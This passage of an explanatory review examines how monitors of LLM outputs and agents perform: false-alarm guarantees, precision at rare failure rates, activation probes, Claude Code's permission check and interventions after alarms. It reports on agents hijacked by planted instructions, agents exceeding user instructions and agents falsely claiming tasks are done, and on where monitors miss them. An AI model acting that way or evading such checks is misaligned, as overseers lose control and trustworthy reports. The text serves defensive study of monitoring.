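*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires exchangeability only within each class, so the proportion of failing runs may change. Its monitor for coding agents learns readable rules from conditions such as a repeated action or a failed tool call. The monitor then accumulates evidence as a gambler accumulates winnings, and raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/α. With α set to 1%, the evidence had to reach 100. Each step that matched the learned rules multiplied it by only about 1.07, so no alarm was possible before step 73.

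On 120 programming tasks that were not in the training data, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, a false-alarm rate of 13.6%. This rate is consistent with the theory because α covers only one source of error. The researchers also allowed for up to 10% of successful training runs that look like failures, and their bound has further terms for rules that change when the training data changes. But with only 22 successful runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 35%, so the test is weak evidence of how well the guarantee works.

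A monitor can try to adapt to each new output. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Reasoning Calibration*, do this for the related decision of when a model's answer is good enough to stop reasoning. Their software adjusts its probe after every reasoning step and calibrates the whole procedure, including the adjustments. On maths problems not used for training or calibration, it saved 67% of the reasoning computation, compared with 25% for a fixed probe, and errors remained rare. The low error rate on these new problems is encouraging, but the method does not guarantee it, because the formal guarantee still requires exchangeability.

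### When no threshold can meet the target

Users may care less about false alarms than about the share of released outputs that are bad. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that a system cannot meet some targets for this share unless it withholds many of its outputs.

Suppose 24 of 100 outputs are wrong and the target is at most 10% wrong among those released. Even a perfect detector, which withholds only wrong outputs, has to withhold x of them so that

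(24 − x) / (100 − x) ≤ 0.10,

which gives x ≥ 15.6. In general, if the model's error rate μ is above the target α, the system must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its outputs. No choice of score or statistical method can avoid this minimum, and more calibration data doesn't help either. An imperfect detector has to withhold more, because it also stops some correct outputs.

Kotte measured the 24% average error on a model with 72 billion parameters picking out names in text. Smaller models had an average error of 80% on a set of open-ended factual questions, so meeting a 10% target would require withholding at least 78% of their answers. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, task, score and target, with targets from 5% to 20%. The most successful statistical method could certify only 80 of these combinations, mostly because the models made too many errors to begin with.

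This limit also shows that a false-alarm guarantee alone doesn't ensure that few released outputs are bad. If 40% of outputs are bad and a monitor stops 5% of the good ones, it needs a recall of about 84% to keep bad outputs to at most 10% of those released. The methods that control false alarms don't guarantee that recall.

A threshold can also fail when conditions change. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another with a target error rate of 10%, and 14 of the 16 transfers exceeded it. Adjusting the threshold along the way didn't reduce that number. A more cautious monitor, which released outputs only while it could certify their error rate, never exceeded the target. On easier data, where the target was achievable, it still released 65% to 97% of outputs.

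But that monitor needs feedback on whether each output was correct, including the ones it withheld. Kotte proves that if a system gets feedback only on the outputs it releases, and conditions can change in any way, no method that ever releases anything can guarantee the target. After a sudden change, the system has no evidence about the new outputs until it has released some, and those may be wrong. A company that wants this kind of guarantee would therefore need a reliable check on the outputs its monitor withholds as well as those it releases.

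## How reliable are drift detectors in practice?

A monitor's AUROC measures how well it ranks outputs, but its users need to know how many of its alarms are correct and how many failures it misses. Studies that fix a threshold and count the errors often find monitors much less useful than their AUROC suggests.

### When failures are rare

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks and drifts on 20 of them. A detector with 64% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate catches about 13 of the 20 and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980, so only 21% of its alarms are correct.

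The share of alarms that are correct is called precision. If π is the share of tasks that drift,

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

The AUROC doesn't depend on π, so it stays the same however rare drift is.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured this effect in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, which tested detectors that read the logs of finished agent runs. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. If 2% of runs were successful attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each correct one. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless runs were designed to be hard to classify.

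Published precision figures can therefore be far too optimistic. In the 11 earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97% to 99%, but 87% of its runs were failures, so flagging every run would have given 87% precision. According to the paper, most alarms would be false at realistic failure rates.

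*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests a detector for agents that wrongly claim to have finished a task. When the detector flagged 10% of the runs in a customer-service simulation, it caught 72% of the false claims, and half of its flags were wrong. The best language-model judge caught 13% with the same number of flags. The paper recommends the detector for deciding which runs people should review first, but not for acting without human review.

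### False alarms add up

False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts at a task, just as they do over repeated checks of one output. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that if each safe attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 22.6% over five attempts, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. If the attempts aren't independent, the figure for ten can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. The false-alarm rate per attempt is therefore not enough to predict how many tasks will be interrupted.

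Even a low false-alarm rate matters when an agent takes many actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check of whether the user has authorised an action, such as a shell command, before the coding agent carries it out. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent harmless actions is 33%.

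The check reaches 0.4% in two stages. A fast filter wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower stage with written reasoning then reviews everything the filter blocked. But the second stage also releases some dangerous actions. On 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between 10% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the system identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved as permission.

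Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later test in which the check blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands. The 1,053 paid human testers who saw the same commands during a coding session blocked 13.6%. Anthropic did not publish a new false-alarm rate, so it isn't clear how often the updated check blocks harmless actions.

### High AUROCs and missed cases

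*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, by Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud, tests whether monitors that read activations can support usable alarms. Gao set thresholds for false-alarm targets of 5% and 10%, using a guarantee that should hold for 95% of calibration sets, and applied them unchanged to test data from four sources:

- Models Under Pressure (MUP), where the monitor predicts whether a request concerns a high-stakes situation
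- LASR, where it predicts whether a model will refuse a request
- AgentDojo, where it predicts whether an agent will carry out a planted instruction
- ST-WebAgentBench, where it predicts whether an agent using business software in a browser will fail its task

| Data and monitor | AUROC | 5% target: recall | 5% target: actual false alarms | 10% target: recall | 10% target: actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
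| MUP, text and activations | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| LASR, text and activations | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, text only | 0.786 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, activations at the last token | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, average activations | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations at the last token | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

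Gao decided in advance that a usable monitor must have at least 80% recall at both targets, and none did. Adding activations still improved recall at the 5% target over text alone, by 26 percentage points on MUP and 11 on LASR.

In the AgentDojo test, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B receives a tool result containing an attacker's instruction, and the monitor reads the model's activations before the agent's next action. Each case consists of ten attempts at the same task. A case counts as a false alarm if any safe attempt crosses the threshold and as caught if any unsafe attempt does, so a case with both kinds of attempt can be both a false alarm and caught. There were 75 cases with at least one safe attempt, 38 with at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 with both.

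The monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% target. The AUROC compares individual attempts, but the threshold depends on the score of the highest-scoring safe attempt in each case. At this target, the threshold was the second-highest of those scores among 100 calibration cases. Two calibration cases with unusually high-scoring safe attempts could therefore raise the threshold above the score of every unsafe attempt in the test, with little effect on the AUROC.

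At the 10% target, the other AgentDojo monitors raised too many false alarms. The monitor using activations at the last token raised them on 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7%). The text monitor and a monitor combining the two each raised them on 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, there would have been only a 0.2% chance of 14 or more false alarms. The test used different user tasks from calibration, and the scores evidently didn't carry over well.

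The number of attempts per case also changed the results. When Gao used only the first attempt from each case and reset the thresholds, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% target with no false alarms. With all ten attempts, it caught 2 of 38. At the 10% target, its recall ranged from 5% to 94% depending on which single attempt Gao used. Results from ten attempts may therefore not apply to an agent that makes only one attempt per task.

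### Why 59 safe cases?

ST-WebAgentBench has no results because Gao could not set a threshold. The strictest threshold that calibration data can support is the highest score among its m safe cases. The chance that such a threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 5% is at most 0.95ᵐ, because all m cases would have to fall in the lower 95% of the distribution. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

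0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.95) ≈ 58.4.

The minimum is therefore 59 safe cases, or 29 for a 10% target. ST-WebAgentBench had 23.

The cases must also be independent. Recording more steps or running the same task ten times produces more scores, but each task still counts as one case. The ST-WebAgentBench test set had 2,237 scored steps from only a few dozen task templates. A monitor without a threshold raises no false alarms, and Gao warns against reporting that as a success.

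The audit has limits. AgentDojo had 38 unsafe cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao set in advance, and catching none of them is compatible with a true recall of up to about 9%. Both agent tests used a single 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo covered one type of attack in four environments. Gao had seen earlier results on MUP and LASR before analysing them, and did not measure the cost of reviewing alarms. The four sources are not a random sample, so the audit can't show how often activation monitors fail in general.

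### Training a warning system on final outcomes

*PrefixGuard* reports better recall with a monitor that reads the agent's log. The researchers trained it using only a record of whether each past run had succeeded. To turn that record into step-by-step labels, they chose a horizon, H, and labeled the prefix ending at each step positive if the run failed and ended no more than H steps later.

With a horizon of H = 3, a failed run of 20 steps has positive labels at steps 17 to 20 and negative labels before that. With an unlimited horizon, all 20 steps have positive labels. Every step of a successful run has a negative label. The labels don't show which step caused the failure, and an early mistake gets a negative label if the run continues for more than H steps after it.

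During a run, the monitor records each step's action, the tool, its inputs and the result, then assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 event categories learned during training. A small recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of the earlier steps, updates the estimated risk of failure. The monitor doesn't need to call a language model.

The researchers trained and tested the monitor on 62,227 runs from four benchmarks. WebArena has agents browse websites, τ²-Bench has them help simulated customers, SkillsBench gives them varied tasks along with packaged instructions, and TerminalBench has them work at a command line. At a target false-alarm rate of 10%, recall averaged over the horizons ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench. The table compares the shortest and longest horizons:

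| Benchmark | H = 3: recall | H = 3: false alarms | H = 3: lead | Unlimited: recall | Unlimited: false alarms | Unlimited: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% | 7.4% | 4% | 66% | 9.1% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 99.7% | 12.3% | 17% | 88% | 10.8% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 74% | 9.0% | 6% | 70% | 10.1% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 9.5% | 22% | 88% | 10.9% | 62% |

Lead is the share of the run that remains when the alarm goes off, averaged over all failed runs, with missed runs counted as zero. With a longer horizon, the monitor warns earlier but often catches fewer failures. On WebArena with H = 3, the lead averaged over only the failures it caught was about 7% of the run, or one step in a run of 15.

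A detector can have high recall even when its warnings come too late to be useful. A simple method that flags unusual combinations of actions caught every failed run on the three benchmarks other than WebArena, with false-alarm rates of 7% to 10%, but its average lead was only 4% to 8%. PrefixGuard's lead, averaged over horizons, was 15% to 39%, depending on the benchmark.

False-alarm rates were about 7% to 9% on WebArena, 7% to 10% on SkillsBench and 10% to 11% on TerminalBench. On τ²-Bench, every trained version of the monitor exceeded the 10% target, with rates of 10.8% to 13.1%. The calibration method may still have worked, since it guarantees the target only on average over calibration sets. With 718 successful runs each for calibration and testing, a difference of 1.6 percentage points from the target would be normal. All the τ²-Bench versions also used the same data split, so an unlucky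 split would affect all of them.

About a third of the τ²-Bench runs failed, which makes a 12.3% false-alarm rate easier to tolerate. If an agent failed on only 20 of 1,000 tasks, the monitor with H = 3 would catch nearly all 20 failures but also raise about 120 false alarms.

### A weak judge, or a difficult question?

The researchers also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model, read 200 prefixes from each benchmark and estimate the chance that the run would fail within three steps. They gave it no examples. They measured its ranking by the area under the curve of precision against recall (AUPRC), on which random scores would get roughly the share of prefixes that are positive:

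| Benchmark | Random scores | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | PrefixGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| SkillsBench | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| TerminalBench | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

On SkillsBench, the judge did no better than chance. This score is imprecise, because at the benchmark's usual rate a sample of 200 prefixes would contain only about 17 positives. The question was also unusual because it depended on when a run would end. Someone who sees a run going badly may not know whether it will stop in three steps or thirty, whereas PrefixGuard had learned from thousands of similar runs when they tend to end. Language models also judged the order of events poorly in Alamdari and colleagues' tests, but neither result shows how well a judge can tell whether a single action breaks a plain instruction.

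### Failing runs and hard tasks

Every task in PrefixGuard's test data also appears in its training data. The monitor could therefore learn which tasks agents usually fail, without learning to recognise a run that is going wrong.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that assigns a risk of 0.1 to every run of the first task and 0.9 to every run of the second has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs, even though it uses no information from the runs themselves. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help anyone decide which attempt to stop.

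The same happened on 80,036 coding runs, where a predictor that used only the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the same task had an AUROC of 0.945. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 10,832 runs of τ²-Bench, the same number as in PrefixGuard's data, this kind of predictor had a median AUROC of 0.855 across settings.

Monitors that read the runs did much worse when the researchers compared only attempts by the same model at the same task. Early in a run, their AUROCs were mostly between 0.50 and 0.55. On one set of coding runs, the AUROC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, but on another it stayed at chance throughout. Probes on hidden states were also weak early in a run.

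Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did not test PrefixGuard, so it is unknown how much of its performance comes from recognising hard tasks. The concern is greatest with an unlimited horizon, where every prefix of a failed run has the same label. With H = 3, the monitor also has to distinguish the last steps of a failed run from its earlier ones, which requires evidence from the run itself. A test on new tasks would help settle the question, but PrefixGuard reports that its performance on unseen tasks and agents has not been measured.

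### What the learned automaton can explain

A risk score doesn't show what went wrong, so PrefixGuard builds a finite automaton from the same event categories. It starts with a tree of all the event sequences in the training data, then merges nodes that have similar failure rates, as long as the same next events also lead to similar failure rates. The resulting automata average 5 to 32 states, depending on the benchmark and horizon, and retain about 91% of the network's AUPRC.

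In one example, two agents try to fix a customer's picture messaging. Both runs start on the same path through the automaton. One agent checks the network mode, switches it from 2G to a faster network and restores the service. The other repeats repairs without changing the mode, and its run reaches a high-risk state at step 13. The paths show where the runs diverged, but a person still has to read the log to learn why.

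The automaton is less reliable as an alarm, and on WebArena it never raised one at the 10% target.

Adding explicit rules can distinguish between runs that the automaton places in the same state. One rule required agents to look something up between any two changes to an account. In one state, the estimated risk of failure within three steps was 9.8% for runs that were following the rule and 30.8% for runs that had already broken it.

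They then checked 359 runs in τ²-Bench's online shop against five rules, such as sending refunds only to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. The agent broke at least one rule in 19 of the 94 failed runs and 21 of the 265 successful ones. In five of those 21, the shop's software never rejected a call, so its checks had not enforced the stated policy.

In another case, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of boots and return other items from the same order. The shop allows only one such request per order, and the customer had said that the exchange mattered more. One agent processed the return first, which blocked the exchange, and failed the task. The other processed the exchange first and succeeded, although it broke the same rule by attempting the return afterwards.

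The 21 successful runs show why task failure is an imperfect substitute for drift. A monitor trained on final outcomes learns to treat these runs as acceptable, and any alarm on them counts as false. But the researchers wrote the rules after inspecting the 94 failures in the same set of runs, so the numbers don't measure how well the rules would work on new runs. The automaton also isn't needed to find the violations, since an independent program produced the same verdicts directly from the logs.

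### Comparing the two studies

It would be easy to conclude from these results that action logs give better warnings than activations. The studies differ in too many ways to support this:

| | *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, AgentDojo test | *PrefixGuard* |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitor predicts | whether the agent will carry out a planted instruction | whether the run will fail |
| What counts as one case | ten attempts at a task | one run |
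| When it checks | once, after the planted instruction arrives | after every step |
| Agent models | one | 39 |
| Test data | 82 cases | 604 to 3,440 runs per benchmark |
| Tasks in the test | new | all present in training |
| False-alarm guarantee | should hold for 95% of calibration sets | holds on average |

Most of these differences favour PrefixGuard. It has more data, familiar tasks and more chances to raise a correct alarm, and it uses a less cautious threshold. To compare the signals fairly, researchers would have to run both monitors on the same agents, with the same definition of failure and the same number of attempts.

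### Why alarms fail

Sometimes a detector's signal is too weak for any threshold to work well, because good and bad outputs have overlapping scores. The LASR monitor had 372 safe requests for calibration but still missed 28% of refusals at the 5% target. Gao also tried a less cautious threshold, without the guarantee, on the version that used only activations, and that version still missed 25%. More calibration data would have helped little.

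Training a monitor for the range of false-alarm rates at which it will be used may help more. In an exploratory test, Gao trained the LASR monitor to perform well at false-alarm rates of up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% target rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Similar training for the 5% target reduced recall from 72% to 57%.

The MUP monitor had only 69 safe requests for calibration, so meeting the 5% false-alarm target required a threshold that flagged none of them. The actual false-alarm rate was 0.7%, far below the target. More calibration data would probably have allowed a lower threshold and raised recall above 64%, without any change to the monitor itself.

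A threshold can also stop working when the model or its inputs change. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with another public version without changing the thresholds. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

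The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in these tests. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and therefore the AUROC stay the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Someone who checked only the AUROC after an update would miss the problem. The operator can fix this by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold. In the first nine tests, this brought the false-alarm rate back to its target without any new labels.

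Resetting a detector's threshold doesn't help if its scores don't rank drifting outputs above normal ones. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on simulated attacks and tested them on AgentDojo runs, where the detectors' AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. But one of the detectors reached 0.996 when they trained and tested it on AgentDojo runs. ELCD's false-alarm rates also rose on new types of rule, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. In such cases, the detector needs new training examples or a different signal.

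AlignmentCheck, the language-model judge that checks whether an agent's goals have changed, transferred better. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo without training it on either benchmark, and its AUROC was 0.930. But with an open model as the judge and the standard alarm rule, only 9.6% of its alarms would be correct if 2% of runs were successful attacks.

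## What happens after an alarm, and does intervening help?

An alarm helps only if the system responds to it, and the response can spoil a good output. The detector described earlier monitored 1,000 tasks, 20 of which drifted, and raised 13 correct alarms and 49 false ones. If the response rescued half of the 13 drifting tasks and ruined a fifth of the 49 good ones, the system would save six or seven tasks and lose about ten, so it would do better without the detector.

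### Possible responses

| Response | What the system does | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust probabilities | makes some next tokens more likely and others less | a good word may lose out, usually without anyone noticing |
| Go back and regenerate | deletes recent tokens or steps and lets the model continue from there | repeated computation, and perhaps a correct answer |
| Remind | adds the requirement or a warning to the context | a few tokens, and possibly a distracted model |
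| Rewrite | has a model revise the finished output | another generation, and possible damage to parts that were right |
| Stop | ends the output or run | the rest of an acceptable output |
| Ask a person | pauses until somebody decides | time, and some of that person's attention for later alarms |

A system can combine blocking with asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a coding agent whose safety check blocks risky actions and prompts the user only if the agent keeps trying blocked actions. This limits interruptions, but the check still occasionally blocks harmless actions.

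### ATLAS-RTC: correcting an output while the model writes it

Cruz (2026), in *ATLAS-RTC*, describes a complete loop of requirement, score and response. It works on structured output, such as tool calls in JSON. The requirement takes the form of an output contract,

C = (S, T, O, V, π, Φ),

with these parts:

- S: structural rules, such as JSON syntax
- T: the tokens allowed at each stage of the output
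- O: rules about the order of the parts
- V: a function that validates the output
- π: the policy for choosing an intervention
- Φ: anchors for the output's meaning, which Cruz leaves to future work

The software tracks which stage the output has reached. It enforces the list of allowed tokens at structural points, such as the opening brace or the name of a field. It relaxes these limits while the model fills in a value, such as a search phrase, because Cruz found that intervening there corrupted the output.

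Before each token, the software calculates several features of the model's probabilities. One is entropy, a measure of how spread out they are:

H = −Σ p(y) × log p(y).

Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, and a 0.9 to 0.1 split has 0.33. Another feature is the invalid token mass, the total probability of tokens that the contract forbids at this stage, which a mask would remove.

A hand-written rule turns the features into a drift score, D. A small classifier, trained on past outputs that kept or broke the contract, estimates the probability of failure, F. The overall risk is

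ρ = max(D, F),

so either number can trigger a response by itself, which also means that a mistake in either can cause a false alarm.

As the risk rises, the software moves from doing nothing to biasing the tokens' scores, lowering the temperature, masking, and finally going back. Suppose the output must start with an opening brace, but the model gives the brace a probability of 0.30, "Sure" 0.60, and everything else 0.10. With these invented numbers, each action alone would have the following effect:

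| Action | Probability of the opening brace |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Add 2 to the brace's score | 76% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | about 20% |
| Mask the invalid tokens | 100% |

Lowering the temperature makes failure more likely here because it favours whichever token is already ahead. It helps only when that token is valid.

At the highest risk level, ATLAS-RTC deletes the last few tokens and continues from the shorter prefix with a strict mask and a stronger bias. It made about 0.8 corrections per run and never went back more than three tokens. Going back three tokens is enough to remove "Sure", but not to reach a mistake made several lines earlier.

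Cruz tested the system on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and counted only the first attempt at each task:

| Task | Ordinary generation | ATLAS-RTC |
|---|---|---|
| JSON with name, age and city | 73.3% | 95.0% |
| JSON with title, year and director | 71.7% | 86.7% |
| JSON with country, capital and population | 25.0% | 48.3% |
| **All JSON tasks** | **56.7%** | **76.7%** |
| Tool call: search | 0% | 96.7% |
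| Tool call: database query | 45.0% | 78.3% |
| Tool call: send an email | 16.7% | 0% |
| **All tool calls** | **20.6%** | **58.3%** |

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. Its abstract gives a rise from 28.3% to 58.3% for tool calls, but the results for the three tools without control average 20.6%, not 28.3%. It also gives both 120 trials in total and 180 for each group of tasks. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, though the result for search is too large to be explained by a counting error.

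The effect on speed varied by task. On the hardest JSON task, the average time fell from 5.5 seconds to 0.7 because the model no longer wrote long malformed answers. The average time for emails rose from 1.5 seconds to 3.4, and every output still failed.

The emails mostly failed because a required field was missing. An ordinary grammar can prevent this by blocking the closing brace until every field has appeared. It would also block openings like "Sure", the main cause of failure without control, at the first token. But Cruz compared ATLAS-RTC only with unconstrained generation, so the experiment can't show whether the drift score and the escalating responses add any benefit over constrained decoding.

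The abstract also reports that the system does worse when a value needs several lines of text, but the results include no test of this. The drift score measures only structure. Cruz acknowledges that it doesn't detect semantic drift, so a well-formed tool call that emails the wrong customer would raise no alarm.

### Rewriting a finished answer

Missing content is easier to fix once the whole answer exists. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tested several ways of rewriting answers to 538 requests, each with up to ten instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a forbidden word.

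In the method that uses the least compute, a language-model judge lists the broken instructions and the model rewrites its answer to fix them. A method that uses more compute generates five rewrites and keeps the one that follows the most instructions according to the judge. With ten instructions, this raised the share that Llama-3.3-70B followed from 66% to 70%, a gain of less than half an instruction per answer. Across all five models, the largest gain was 7 percentage points with two instructions and 4 points with ten.

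The judge was part of the problem, since it was right only 73% of the time. When exact checking programs chose among the five rewrites instead, Llama reached 75%. For requirements like these, using a program to choose can therefore get about twice the improvement from the same rewrites.

Explaining to the model why it had broken an instruction slightly reduced the gain. Generating five answers from scratch helped less than generating five rewrites.

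Rewriting did little visible damage to the main task. With ten instructions, it caused seven more answers (1.3%) to fail a check of whether they still related to the request. It caused no such failures with two or four instructions. But the check is weak, because an answer can stay on topic and still lose a fact or gain an error in the rewrite.

Other evidence suggests that revision can undo good work. EconoTimes' *Gemini Prompt Checklist Cut False Reversals; On-Demand Betting Lagged in Pooled Tests* (2026) describes a study by Google-affiliated researcher Nghi D. Q. Bui in which five Gemini models mistakenly reversed 12.2% of the code requirements they had already satisfied. Prompting them with a checklist cut this to 0.02%. A monitor that tracks which requirements the output already meets could supply such a list along with the alarm.

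Repeated rewriting also has limits when requirements conflict. Elder and colleagues give the example of writing at least 300 words without repeating any. Answers followed fewer instructions when the requirements conflicted more, both before and after rewriting. Asking the user which requirement matters more may be more useful in such cases.

### How can an accurate critic make an agent worse?

Interrupting an agent partway through a task is riskier than revising a finished text. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict from each step whether a run would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 but reduced the number of tasks that agents completed, according to Gao, who cites the study in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*.

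The system intervened when the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, up to three times per run. In one version, it undid the agent's latest action and let the agent try again. In the other, it left the action in place and added a warning. The researchers ran both versions with and without a correction for overconfident predictions.

The benchmarks were HotPotQA (questions that need several searches), GAIA (varied assistant tasks) and ALFWorld (simulated household chores). This table gives the share of tasks completed:

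| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 55% | 50% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70% | 70% | 67% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 38% | 35% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34% | 31% | 23% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 47% | 17% | 12% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 15% | 16% | 13% |
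| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16% | 17% | 15% |

Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with a short formula. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d).

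In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time. Intervening rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and disrupted about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d). At these rates, intervening helps only if more than 82% of tasks would otherwise fail, a condition the pilot met. The predicted gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. On all 202 tasks, the best variant gained 2.8 points. The estimate of d is rough because the pilot had so few successful runs to disrupt.

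The formula does not include the AUROC, and r and d depend on both the critic and what the agent does next. A correct alarm does not help if the agent has no better idea, and the agent may drop a good idea after a false alarm. Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. After a single rollback, an agent would often abandon a correct answer and start unnecessary searches, which set off more alarms until the agent had used up its three interventions.

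Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. With Qwen on HotPotQA, all six thresholds the researchers tried, from 0.4 to 0.9, gave a lower success rate than having no critic. At the usual threshold of 0.6, the success rate was 51%, barely better than the 49% from intervening equally often at random.

The critic may also have been less useful than its AUROC implies. Each step in its training data was labelled with the final outcome of the run, and only 21 tasks were held out for testing. Part of the score could therefore come from recognising hard tasks, a problem Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found in other failure predictors. They cite the critic study as a reason to test whether a monitor's signal improves decisions as well as predictions.

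Even if the system had predicted perfectly which HotPotQA runs would fail and intervened only in those, success would have risen by only an estimated 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11 points, but this requires a reliable way to choose and doesn't suit tasks where the agent sends emails or moves money along the way.

These interventions were deliberately simple, and better ones might do less damage. TRAC's reduced violations without a significant loss of task performance. But more detailed feedback isn't always safer. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the generic warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen's success rate rose from 50% to 54%, still below its rate without a critic, and MiniMax's fell from 37% to 25%.

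The researchers recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention before deploying it, and never intervening in the first two steps. They tested this pilot method only on ALFWorld, and warn that its estimates probably won't carry over to a different kind of task.

### Recovering after an agent has drifted

Going back doesn't undo anything that an agent has already sent, paid or deleted. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, therefore choose the response according to what the agent did while it was off task:

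| Type of drift | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient read drift | the agent only read data, after a one-off mistake | go back to before the drift and continue |
| Persistent read drift | the agent only read data, but the cause, such as a malicious email, is still there | go back and warn the agent about the cause |
| Write drift | the agent changed something, for example by sending money | ask a person |

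A separate detector has to supply the step where drift may have begun. A small language model then works backwards from there:

1. It decides whether the step served the user's task.
2. If not, it lists what the agent read and changed.
3. For any changes, it identifies the apps involved, so that the software can fetch their documentation.
4. It uses the documentation to judge which changes are reversible.
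5. After several acceptable steps in a row, it stops and chooses between going back and writing a report for a person.

The researchers trained a model with 2 billion parameters to do all five jobs. They tested it on 40 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, after inserting a malicious instruction that sent the agent off to do a different task. The table shows how much of the original work the agents completed:

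| Agent and type of drift | No drift | Drift, no recovery | Small trained model | Agent's own model in the same role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, transient | 35.3% | 0% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, persistent | 42.5% | 0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, persistent | 20.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

Without the special training, the small model recovered nothing in the transient test. The weaker agent benefited less because, after going back, it often failed to use the warning about the malicious instruction. The 45.0% result is higher than the one without drift, but the researchers attribute the difference to chance because there were only 40 tasks.

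These results show that recovery is possible when drift has occurred. Every test run had drifted, so the experiment didn't measure what the method does after a false alarm. The planted instruction also caused a sudden and complete change of task, which is easier to recognise than an agent reading slightly more data than it should.

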